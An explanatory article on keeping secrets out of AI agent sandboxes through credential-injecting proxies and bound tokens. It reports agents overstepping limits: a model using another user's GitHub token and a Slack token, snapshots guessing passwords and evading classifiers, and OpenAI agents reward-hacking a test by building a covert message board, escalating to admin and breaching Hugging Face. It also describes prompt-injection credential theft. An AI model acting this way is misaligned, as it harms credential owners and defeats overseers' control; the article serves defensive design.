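# Giving an AI agent access to services without giving it the secrets

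## Agents, credentials and the proxy between them

Credential injection lets a program use an online service without having the password, key or token that the service requires. A separate program, running in an environment the first cannot access, holds the secret and adds it to each outgoing request. Server engineers have used versions of this for years. Since late 2025, several companies have built it into the environments where they run AI agents, because agents run code that nobody has reviewed and act on text that strangers may have written.

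### How an agent calls a service

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal someone has set. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as a hybrid: ordinary software wrapped around one or more models, with a memory, tools, and an outside environment for the tools to act on. Unlike a conventional program, whose steps a developer writes in advance, an agent relies on its model to choose the steps during the job, and anything the model reads along the way can change them.

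The model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from the company that makes the Claude models, separates the parts that turn text into action. The harness is the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox is where the agent's code runs, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks that code can reach. When the model's output asks for a command, the harness sends the command to the sandbox, the sandbox runs it, and the printed result goes back to the model as more text. Calling an outside service needs no special machinery. The command opens a network connection, sends a request and prints the answer. (Engineers use the word workload for a running program together with its environment; here it means the one the agent acts in.)

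The example throughout is a coding agent that fixes bugs in a single repository. It reads a ticket, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request for a human to review. Its harness runs inside the sandbox, as Anthropic assumes in its deployment guide for the coding agent Claude Code, so calls to the language model also come from the sandbox. The agent needs four services, which don't all accept the same kind of credential.

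| Service | What the agent does there | What the service accepts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | Sends text and gets the model's reply | An API key in a header |
| GitHub API | Reads issues, opens pull requests | A token |
| Internal ticket service | Reads bug reports, updates their status | A client certificate and its private key |
| Object store (file storage in the cloud) | Fetches test data, uploads logs | A signature computed for each request |

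### What a credential proves

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of who is calling. The commonest kind on the web is the bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard for using such tokens, specify that any party in possession can use one "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The caller does not have to prove that it controls a cryptographic key, or anything else. In practice the token is a string of characters in a header, one of the labelled lines at the top of a web request:

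`Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`

The service checks the string and assumes the request comes from whoever is supposed to have it. A copy is identical to the original, so a thief can use the string from another machine until the token expires or somebody revokes it. The sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds, but many API keys have no expiry date. An API key sent in a header is also a bearer credential, whatever the header is called, so this applies to both the model API and GitHub in the example.

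The ticket service and the object store are stricter because the client proves that it holds a key without sending it. The ticket service uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which client and server both prove their identity with certificates. The client signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The object store expects a signature computed from the request and a secret key. Intercepting the traffic therefore doesn't reveal the key, but someone who copies it from the client's disk can impersonate the client, just as the thief with the bearer token can. Similarly, a sender-constrained token works only together with a private key held by its rightful client, so a thief needs both to use it.

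A credential also has a scope, the set of actions and resources it permits. Under the standard, the server should refuse a request that needs more than the token allows and return an `insufficient_scope` error. In the example, a well-chosen GitHub token would let its user read and change one repository and open pull requests there, and would not work anywhere else.

### Where secrets usually sit, and who can read them

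Programs normally get their credentials from environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to a program at startup), from configuration files, or from secrets that the hosting platform mounts as files. The names of these variables and files are conventional enough to guess. Docker's *Manage credentials*, part of the documentation for its agent sandboxes, lists the usual variables for eleven services, including `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN`. The command-line tools for Amazon's cloud look for keys in `~/.aws/credentials`. *Secrets*, a manual page for the container system Kubernetes, describes how to give a container its secrets as files or environment variables, and warns that the base64 encoding Kubernetes uses for them obscures the values without protecting them.

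All of these places exist so that programs can read them, and the operating system does not check which part of a program is reading, or why. According to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment. So if the coding agent's harness started with the GitHub token in a variable, the test suite has the token too, as does the installation script of every package the agent downloads, unless somebody removed it first. A process's starting environment can also be read as a file, according to Arch Linux's */proc/pid/environ*, and another process of the same user will often pass the permission check.

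An agent that can run commands can read a secret stored this way with one short command. An attacker can make it do so through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent reads, such as a bug report or a README. Anthropic describes an early version of its hosted agents in which the code the model generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to open new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

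Credentials stored in files are no safer. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read `~/.aws/credentials` and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The exercise tested only one prompt, written by a professional and delivered through a trusted user, so the result doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general. It does show that nothing about the file itself prevented the agent from reading the credentials and sending them out.

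Starting the agent with a clean environment is a partial remedy. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a shell wrapper to remove inherited variables such as `GH_TOKEN` and any that begin with `AWS_`. This is worth doing for credentials the agent doesn't need, but the coding agent needs GitHub, and removing `GH_TOKEN` would stop it from working.

### The request in one pass

Suppose the agent has fixed its bug and needs to open a pull request. Code in the sandbox sends the request to GitHub without the token. The request first reaches an injecting proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, holds the token, and has rules about which destinations may receive it. The proxy adds the token to the header and forwards the request to GitHub, which handles it as an ordinary authenticated call and creates the pull request. The proxy then passes GitHub's response back to the agent, which receives the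 number of the new pull request but not the token.

Many client programs won't start without a key. The usual solution is to give them a placeholder, a dummy value that the outside service would reject. In Docker's version, the sandbox typically holds the text `proxy-managed` in place of the key, and the proxy on the host machine overwrites the authentication header before the request goes out. An attacker who tricks the agent into printing its environment then gets the placeholder instead of the key.

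Anthropic recommends this arrangement in its guide and notes that the proxy can also refuse destinations that are not on a list, log every request, and keep the credentials in one place instead of giving each agent a copy. These benefits depend on all the traffic going through the proxy, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds.

A sidecar, a helper container that runs beside a workload and handles its network traffic or authentication, can do the same work. In *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, a tutorial from the cloud computing company Modal, the sandbox calls the sidecar instead of the protected service, and the sidecar makes the real call. The ticket service in the example needs an arrangement like this because it uses mutual TLS. There is no header to fill in, so whatever holds the private key has to make the connection itself.

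The proxy must also identify which sandbox is calling, or one customer's agent could use another customer's token. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows a proxy that chooses the key based on the identifier of the container that sent the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that in the web version of Claude Code, the git client inside the sandbox identifies itself to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose, which GitHub would not accept. The proxy verifies the credential and checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before attaching the real GitHub token.

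### Holding, access and purpose

People who discuss these systems often confuse three questions: whether the agent holds the secret, whether it has access to the service, and whether anybody authorised a particular use of that access. Injecting the credential at the proxy changes the first answer but leaves the other two largely unchanged.

Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, notes that a human developer may need to see a credential to debug an integration, but an agent usually needs only "the effect of the credential", meaning the ability to call a certain API. An SSH agent works on a similar principle. It keeps a user's private keys and signs data on request. When Docker forwards an SSH agent into a sandbox, the code there can ask for signatures but cannot read or copy the key. Access therefore ends when the sandbox does, whereas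 a copied key would keep working.

An agent that doesn't handle a token may still be able to read it. For git in its hosted agents, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to clone the code when the sandbox starts, then configures the local git remote to use it, so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Git ordinarily stores a remote's address, including any token someone has put in it, in a plain text file inside the repository. In its post describing this setup, Anthropic also sets the stronger aim that tokens should never be reachable from the sandbox, but it doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the git setup meets that aim.

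Hiding a credential from an agent does not by itself limit what the agent can do with it. If the GitHub token permits deleting branches, and the proxy adds it to every request bound for GitHub, a hijacked agent can delete branches without ever seeing the token.

Restricting the purpose of a request is harder still, because a scope lists only actions and resources. A token that lets the agent comment on an issue lets it post either an explanation of the fix or private source code. A proxy that checks only the destination will authenticate both requests. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Both the agent and a proxy that signs whatever the agent sends can be confused deputies.

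### From server software to agent sandboxes

Efforts to keep credentials out of application code predate agents. In a service mesh, a proxy beside each program makes the encrypted connections to other programs and presents the certificates, so the application's code never handles them. Workload identity aims to remove the need for a stored secret. A platform issues an identity to a running workload based on where and how it runs, and the workload can then use token exchange (RFC 8693) to trade one token for another with a different audience, scope or lifetime. Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has similarly recommended identifying programs inside a cluster with short-lived tokens that rotate automatically, rather than older tokens that never expired.

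The Kubernetes manual also describes a simple precursor of the injecting proxy. It suggests splitting a server into a front end that deals with users and a separate signer container that holds the private key and answers simple signing requests. An attacker who breaks into the front end must then trick it into doing something "rather arbitrary", which the manual says may be harder than getting it to read a file. That is a reasonable assumption for a fixed program but a much weaker one for an agent, whose job is to do things that nobody specified in advance.

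Cloudflare gives two reasons why existing methods did not suit agents well. First, an agent's operator cannot fully trust the workload, so it cannot simply give the workload a token. Second, an agent could exchange an identity token for a very short-lived access token, but many services do not support this, so each platform would have to build its own exchange. A proxy works with existing services without requiring them to change.

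Anthropic made the earliest of the companies' dated announcements on 20 October 2025, when it introduced the git proxy for Claude Code on the web. Docker had an experimental version of its sandboxes by the end of that year. On 30 January 2026, Docker (2026) announced that they now ran in microVMs (small virtual machines). The post covered isolation but not credentials. By 16 February, Docker (2026) had explained in another post that its proxy injects API keys and that the sandbox never stores them. Cloudflare followed on 13 April with outbound Workers, small programs that intercept a sandbox's requests and can add a secret to them. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, published Loganathan's account of its Auth Proxy on 21 May.

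Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, linked to Anthropic's longer account of its containment methods on 30 May, describing it as just published. In its desktop product Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for each session. That token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials.

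These are publication dates, and any of the companies may have run such a proxy privately before writing about it. The companies are also vendors describing their own products. Willison often complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for an outsider to judge how far to trust them, and he praised the Anthropic post as an exception.

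## Why an agent with a goal may misuse credentials

Giving an agent access to a credential can cause harm in three ways. An attacker can steer the agent with prompt injection. The agent can leak the secret by accident. Or the agent can use the credential for something its owner never intended, because doing so helps it finish the task. A defence against one of these may not prevent the others. For example, a model that ignores every malicious instruction in a bug report can still paste a log file containing a token into a public comment.

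### Attackers and accidents

Prompt injection is the best measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July, gives results for Shade, an automated attacker from the company Gray Swan. Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. Adding probes, which check the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them, cut those figures to 0.18% and four scenarios. If an agent reads a public bug tracker, the number of scenarios is more useful than the percentage of attempts, since an attacker can file more than one bug report.

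The test favours the attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. A real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. But newer models aren't always more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against that model, compared with 2.34% against the older Opus 4.7. None of these figures is specific to credentials, but if an agent follows an attacker's instructions, the attacker can ask for anything the agent can reach.

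The evidence on accidental leaks is thinner. In the running example, the agent could easily leak the token after a failed test. It prints its environment to see which settings are in force, and the output, including the token, goes into a log that it uploads to the object store. In the nearest documented case, Claude Mythos Preview posted confidential code, rather than a key, on a public GitHub page against the user's intent. The account is second-hand, from *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's findings on the model.

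The possible consequences of a leak are better documented. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident described below, in July 2026 an OpenAI agent found 14 working user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, in a public dataset. OpenAI does not say how the credentials got there.

Keeping the real token out of the sandbox prevents accidental leaks and the simplest attack, because the agent has only a placeholder to print.

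### The argument from goals

The remaining route needs neither an attacker nor a slip. The argument for taking it seriously has three premises:

1. A credential is useful for many ends, including ends its owner never had in mind.
2. Training rewards a model for finishing its task.
3. A service that accepts a bearer token does not check why the caller is using it.

Suppose the coding agent is fixing a bug that depends on a private library. Its own GitHub token can't read the library, but a colleague's token is in a shared folder. Using that token would solve the problem, the agent's training has favoured solving problems, and GitHub would accept the request. According to this argument, agents in this position will sometimes use the token because they are trying hard to do what somebody asked, even if they have no hidden plan or desire for power.

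The first premise, that a credential allows actions beyond its task, is nearly always true. A token that can open a pull request may also be able to push a branch or read other people's issues. An owner can limit these actions by issuing a narrower token, but few can rule them out, since even a token that only permits comments can be used to post private code.

The second premise is more open to dispute. In reinforcement learning, the training process scores each attempt at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the result, an attempt that broke the rules to reach it scores as well as one that followed them. OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed the training of the models in the Hugging Face incident. One agent had instructions to publish a post on a local test site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time.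 The agent gained administrator rights on the machine and changed the time anyway. OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this. It also charts how often the model probed off-limits infrastructure, and the rate rose over part of one training run.

Training can also penalise misuse of credentials, and AI companies try to ensure that it does. Anthropic ran an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes for Opus 5 and reported "some instances" in which the model worked around a restriction to reach a tool, credentials or information it was not meant to have. It does not say how often these episodes were rewarded. In a published example of a milder fault, the user asked only for an explanation, but the model also fixed a bug, and the episode earned no reward. It is therefore too strong to say that training generally rewards misuse. There is good evidence for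 the weaker claim that training rewards finishing a task and that the scoring sometimes misses how the agent did it. That is enough to produce occasional misuse, but it gives no reason to expect habitual misuse.

The third premise is true of bearer tokens by definition, even when their scope is narrow. If tokens were sender-constrained, the coding agent couldn't use a colleague's token unless the colleague's private key was in the same folder. The agent could still misuse its own token, because it is the rightful client and can prove that it holds the key. Someone may later notice the request if the service logs it, but by then it has gone through.

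The argument also depends on unstated conditions. The agent has to be stuck, a useful credential has to be within reach, and the model has to go ahead when it could stop and ask. Models often do stop, and we can only learn how often they don't by observing them.

### Borrowed tokens at Anthropic

The clearest cases come from Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6. Late in the model's training, Anthropic's staff used several snapshots of it for their own work and reported anything surprising, which produced hundreds of observations.

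In one case, an employee asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but the model was not authenticated. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched, found a misplaced personal access token on an internal system and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user.

In another case, the model needed to search an internal knowledge base but had no tool to do it. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used the token to message a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the user's name.

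The Slack case is more debatable than the GitHub case, where the model had no comparable excuse. In the Slack case, staff had deliberately given it broad permissions on the computer, and the token belonged to the person it was working for, so it arguably had permission to use what it found. But permission to run programs on someone's computer doesn't obviously include permission to speak for them in front of their colleagues.

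Neither case involved an attacker, and both agents were doing ordinary office work. As in the argument, each agent lacked access that its task required, and a working credential happened to be nearby.

Anthropic does not report how often this happened. It ran an automated monitor over about 10% of the model's actions in internal use of Claude Code and found "occasional incidents" of the same sort, including aggressive acquisition of tokens. It also saw the model fall back on broader permissions when narrower ones failed.

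In a separate experiment, Anthropic built computer tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, each with an obviously forbidden shortcut, such as credentials that would get the agent past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it was more likely than earlier models to use milder workarounds that the user probably didn't want, such as writing an email itself when the one it was supposed to forward did not exist. It still did this when discouraged by the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model).

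Later models did better on some of these measures, but the problem remained. *Section 4a* reports that Mythos Preview looked for credentials in low-level data about running programs and sometimes obtained ones for a messaging service. Anthropic monitored most of Opus 4.8's internal traffic and describes no case like the GitHub or Slack one among its findings. The closest is an early snapshot that tried to guess a system's root password. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, except for limits on network requests, which it got around about as often.

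Monitoring of Opus 5 found what Anthropic calls very rare attempts to reach a service by illegitimate means. During one evaluation, an intermediate snapshot of the model was accidentally logged out of a service. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. These attempts, together with more frequent ones to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the attempts served the user's task and not some independent goal. This fits the argument, which doesn't require the agent to have a goal of its own.

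These reports do not establish a trend in credential misuse. The Opus 4.6 cases came mostly from staff who noticed something odd, while the Opus 5 figure is an upper bound on a broad category that includes much more than credential misuse. That figure is also a rate per completion, meaning a single response from the model. An agent fixing one bug may produce hundreds of completions, so the rate per session could be far higher than 0.01%.

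It also seems unsafe to assume that an agent will follow the rules it knows. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model still sometimes acts recklessly in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicate it is aware of the transgression at the time. Near the end of its development, Opus 5 fetched a web page by a method its instructions ruled out, after quoting the rule in its reasoning and arguing that it did not really apply. Anthropic notes that the model did not tell the user.

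Like Anthropic, OpenAI has seen this happen. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how a model in limited internal use knowingly worked around a check on credentials. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it with new safeguards.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Unlike the cases so far, in which a single agent borrowed a single credential, the incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 involved many agents and credentials. It began more than two months before the disclosure, with a credential the agents were supposed to have.

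OpenAI trains and tests its models in containers that it intends to keep off the open internet. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, inside the research environment. It gave the agents a credential for fetching packages, which many workloads shared by design.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and writing their own. Over time, the notes became a message board where agents asked for files and exchanged information. OpenAI states that the agents built and used the board with the shared credential and did not exploit a vulnerability.

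This is a purer case of misuse than the stolen GitHub token, because OpenAI had issued the credential to these agents, the service accepted it and allowed the requests, and only the purpose was wrong. OpenAI's timeline calls it a reader credential, which suggests that whoever set it up did not expect anyone to write messages with it. Many workloads shared it, so the credential alone could not have shown which agent had written what. A proxy that injected the same credential into every request would not have helped, because the agents were misusing access they were meant to have.

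The agents also used credentials that nobody had given them. On 13 May an agent with controlled web access used a publicly exposed Hugging Face user token to look for a file. On 26 May others found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared package credential into administrator access. After the service went down under heavy agent activity on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

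This barely slowed the agents. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, they had found another way to leave each other notes in the rebuilt service. Agents also reached the internet again that day. On 10 July, one of them came across the 14 user credentials in the public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face and posted the credentials on the new message board for the others.

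Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to break into its production systems. They ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. At each stage they also obtained more credentials, for cloud accounts, a private network and the company's messaging platform. Inside OpenAI on 19 July, agents used cloud credentials they had obtained to read 956 secrets from a central store. The scope of any one credential was a poor guide to the harm it could do, because it was most useful for obtaining other credentials.

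### Stuck agents

The test at the centre of the incident, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model, across many attempts. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task some model had solved.

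This is the best quantitative support for the idea that agents use forbidden means when the permitted ones fail, but it is not quite proof. Hard tasks also keep an agent working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the board, so some of the effect may come from having more time to find it. A task that was never solved is also not necessarily impossible, although the test's creators have said that some of the tasks may be.

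The difference between a task with no solution and one that is too hard matters little to somebody running a coding agent, since both leave the agent stuck with time remaining. Real bug trackers contain both kinds. A ticket may describe a fault that nobody can reproduce, or one whose cause is in a repository the agent can't open.

OpenAI attributes the behavior to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test and went looking for them. In this explanation, the credentials were a means to a better score, much as the Slack token had been a means to an answer from the knowledge base.

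### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, which was the clearest change to credentials themselves. Later that month it cut the research containers off from Artifactory and then removed the service from that environment, so a package credential no longer gave access to anything there. It also rebuilt the compromised systems.

OpenAI's longer-term plan for hardening its research infrastructure consists of network restrictions, stronger isolation, regular automated security testing, and monitoring. As part of the monitoring, OpenAI promises a common baseline that covers identity and access management, which controls who may use what. The plan doesn't commit to giving each workload its own credential, shortening the life of credentials, or narrowing what they permit. This is a little surprising, because elsewhere in the same document OpenAI lists least privilege,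 which means granting only the access a job needs, among the fundamentals that "remain as vital as ever". OpenAI may well have made such changes without publishing them, but the published plan relies mainly on isolating the agents and monitoring what they do.

### The case for the defence

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier, and there are serious reasons not to generalize from it to ordinary coding agents. The models were running without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype, trained for persistence and never meant for release. The test also asked agents to break into systems.

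After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this rate can be more than 100 times lower with the harness and system prompt its products use than with the lighter prompts it uses in research. It also says that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it tested.

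Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. Those models were also running without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access.

The objection should lower estimates of how often a production agent will do something like this, but not to zero. OpenAI's figure comes from preliminary experiments and measures attacks on infrastructure, so it doesn't establish a hundredfold drop in the misuse of credentials, which can be as inconspicuous as a note in a package store. The message board began in a training run where the agent was trying to get a protein file, with no hacking test involved. The Opus 4.6 cases happened while staff were using the model for routine work.

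System prompts also vary widely in how much they help. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, it cheated on 50% of them. A prompt telling it to report infeasible tasks reduced this to 23%. That test measured faked solutions, not credential misuse, so it can't correct OpenAI's figure. But it suggests that a hundredfold improvement is worth checking for each model and each kind of misbehaviour.

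But suppose that production safeguards do cut credential misuse a hundredfold. The following figures are invented for illustration. If one session in 100 would otherwise end in some misuse of a credential, the safeguards reduce that to one in 10,000. A company that runs 50,000 sessions a month should still expect

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

misuses a month. If the sessions are independent, the chance of getting through a month without any is below 1%. A small team with 500 sessions a month should expect one misuse in about 20 months, and might reasonably spend its effort elsewhere first.

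Most of the five misuses might be no worse than the Slack message, which was presumptuous and perhaps embarrassing. The harm from the worst one depends on what the credential permits, which the owner controls far more directly than the model's behaviour. The assumption that misuses are independent is also optimistic. The agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials shared them on the board, giving every agent that read it an opportunity to misuse them. A fleet of agents with a shared place to write may go for months without a misuse and then have many at once.

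Some misuse will also go unnoticed, so a count of known cases is a lower bound, even when a company has every transcript of its own tests. Anthropic looked for incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests in which models also turned out to have had access. When Anthropic searched those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

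So an operator has good reason not to rely on the model's restraint to keep a credential safe. But simply taking credentials away can leave the agent with a reason to look for others. The agent in the GitHub case looked for a token because it had a legitimate job to do and no way to authenticate. An agent that can open its pull request through a proxy has one less reason to search the file system for somebody else's token. None of the companies has published a measurement of how much this helps, and an agent that finds a stray token can still try to use it to bypass the proxy.

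## Choosing where the credential is kept

An operator who can't rely on the agent's restraint still has to give it access to its four services and store each service's credential somewhere. The four usual places differ in what a thief can copy and how long the copy works.

### Four placements

Keeping a long-lived key inside the sandbox is the easiest option to set up, because the operator doesn't have to run anything else. But a stolen copy works until somebody revokes the key. Cloudflare calls this method arguably the simplest and the least secure, and points out that an operator who can't trust the agent will have to arrange expiry and rotation anyway, which makes the setup much less simple.

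A short-lived token inside the sandbox works the same way but expires after minutes or hours. Something outside the sandbox has to issue the tokens and deliver new ones, and the service has to accept them.

The sandbox can also hold a sender-constrained token, if the service supports it and somebody protects the matching private key.

The last option is to keep the credential outside the sandbox and have a proxy inject it. This works even with services that accept nothing better than an API key, but the operator has to run the proxy and make sure traffic can't bypass it.

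In practice, the service often determines where the credential is kept. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, programs that connect agents to tools and data. In that analysis, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the framework that the standards for sender-constrained tokens build on.

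### Lifetime and possession

How long a credential works and who can read it are separate choices. If a proxy holds a key that never expires, the agent can't copy it, but an intruder in the proxy can, and the copy will work for months. The agent can copy a 15-minute token kept in its sandbox, but a thief must use it quickly. The strongest arrangement is a short-lived token that only the proxy holds.

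Here is an illustrative comparison, with invented figures. Somebody copies the coding agent's GitHub credential, and the operator notices after 30 days. If it was a key with no expiry date, the thief could use it for

30 × 24 = 720 hours.

If the token lasted 15 minutes, the thief had at most that long to use it, which is 2,880 times less. If it was a sender-constrained token and the thief didn't get the private key, the copy never worked. If the credential was injected, there was no credential in the sandbox to copy.

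The factor of 2,880 overstates the benefit of short-lived tokens. Fifteen minutes is plenty of time for a script to download a private repository. A malicious package that stays in the sandbox for the whole 30 days can also copy each new token as it arrives. And if the sandbox holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, the thief will take that instead.

Injection has a similar weakness. The same malicious package could send requests through the proxy for all 720 hours without ever obtaining the credential. The operator still benefits, because this access ends when the sandbox does.

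### Binding a token to a certificate

Two internet standards define sender-constrained tokens. In the older one, RFC 8705, the token works only with a particular client certificate. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, specify these steps:

1. The client uses its certificate to open a mutual TLS connection to the authorization server, which issues the tokens.
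2. The authorization server issues a token and associates it with a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The server can write the hash into the token itself, in a field called `x5t#S256`, or give it to the service on request.
3. The client opens a mutual TLS connection to the service with the same certificate, and sends the token.
4. The service computes the hash of the certificate on that connection and compares it with the one for the token. If they differ, it rejects the request with a 401 error.

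A thief who has only the token fails at the last step. A copy of the certificate doesn't help, because the thief can't prove possession of its private key.

Under this scheme, the service has to request a certificate before it sees the token, so it must know in advance which addresses need mutual TLS. Replacing a certificate invalidates the tokens bound to it, so the client has to fetch new ones.

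If a proxy decrypts the agent's traffic to add a header, the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the sandbox's. The token then works only if the authorization server bound it to the proxy's certificate, so the proxy has to be the client when the token is issued.

### Signing each request with DPoP

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the standard published as RFC 9449, put the proof in the request instead of the connection:

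1. The client creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it adds a header containing a proof, a short message that includes the public key and carries a signature made with the private key.
2. The authorization server checks the signature and binds the token to the public key.
3. For each request to the service, the client signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The service checks the proof, and checks that the key that signed it is the one bound to the token.

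Each field in the proof prevents a particular kind of reuse.

| Field | Contents | Reuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `htm`, `htu` | The request's method and address | Sending the proof to a different address |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using an old proof |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Using a proof twice, if the service keeps track |
| `ath` | A hash of the token | Using the proof with another token |
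| `nonce` (if the server demands it) | A recent value chosen by the server | Using proofs signed long in advance |

Although the nonce is optional, it is important for agents. Code that controls the client can sign proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere with the token. Without a nonce, these proofs work until the access token expires. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, avoiding the bank's audit controls.

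A service that only supports bearer tokens will probably accept a DPoP token without checking the binding. An operator can test this by sending a token without a proof and seeing whether the service refuses it. The proof also doesn't cover the request body, so it can't show that the agent sent the right comment or code.

Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP no longer guarantees security if an attacker can run code in the client. That would be an emergency in a web application, but a coding agent runs package scripts and test suites that nobody has reviewed, so its operator should assume from the start that an attacker can run code there. The private key should at least be kept where that code can't read it, because a thief who finds the key in a file beside the token will copy both.

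### Google's Agent Identity

Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a commercial product that uses both kinds of binding. Google gives each deployed agent a certificate and an identifier in the format of SPIFFE, a standard for naming workloads. The certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. When the agent requests access tokens for Google's cloud services, Google binds the tokens to the certificate. Developers can't create long-lived keys for these identities, and by default each workload has its own identity, whereas the package credential in OpenAI's incident was shared.

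When the agent calls Google's services directly, it uses mutual TLS. If its traffic goes through Agent Gateway, a Google proxy in preview, the mutual TLS connection ends there, and the certificate no longer proves anything to the service behind the gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, the gateway therefore supplies a DPoP proof. Google checks that the same key produced both this proof and an earlier one, made when the agent received its identity. The platform manages the key pair.

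The certificate's private key may be easier to reach. Google's *_agent_identity_utils.py* (2025), part of its Python authentication library, reads the agent's certificate from a file. Google's configuration format for workload certificates also includes a path to a private key file. If the agent's key is in such a file and the agent's code can read it, malicious code can take the key along with the token. The certificate's short life would then be the main limit on the damage.

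Operators can also turn the binding off with an environment variable. Google Cloud advises against this because it leaves the tokens open to theft and replay, but accepts that some operators will need to, for example to inject a token directly into a header. The library reads the variable in the agent's own process. If it can't find the certificate, its error message suggests setting the variable to false. An agent stuck on that error might well do so, much as other agents have worked around failed logins. Operators should test whether code in the container can get a working unbound token this way.

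Bound tokens for Google's cloud don't help with outside services such as GitHub, so Google stores the credentials for those services in a vault. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity auth manager overview*, Google's agent development kit fetches the credential and adds the header before sending the request. If the kit runs in the same environment as the agent's code, that code might be able to read the credential. An earlier version of the overview promised that, with Agent Gateway and the Gemini Enterprise product, only the gateway would decrypt end users' credentials. The later version omits this promise, so a customer should ask whether it still holds.

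### Keys held in hardware

Ganesan proposes using hardware to prevent keys from being copied. In this design, a separate program called the authenticator runs outside the agent's sandbox and creates a different key for each agent and service. It creates the keys inside a security chip or a protected area of a cloud processor, and software can't export them.

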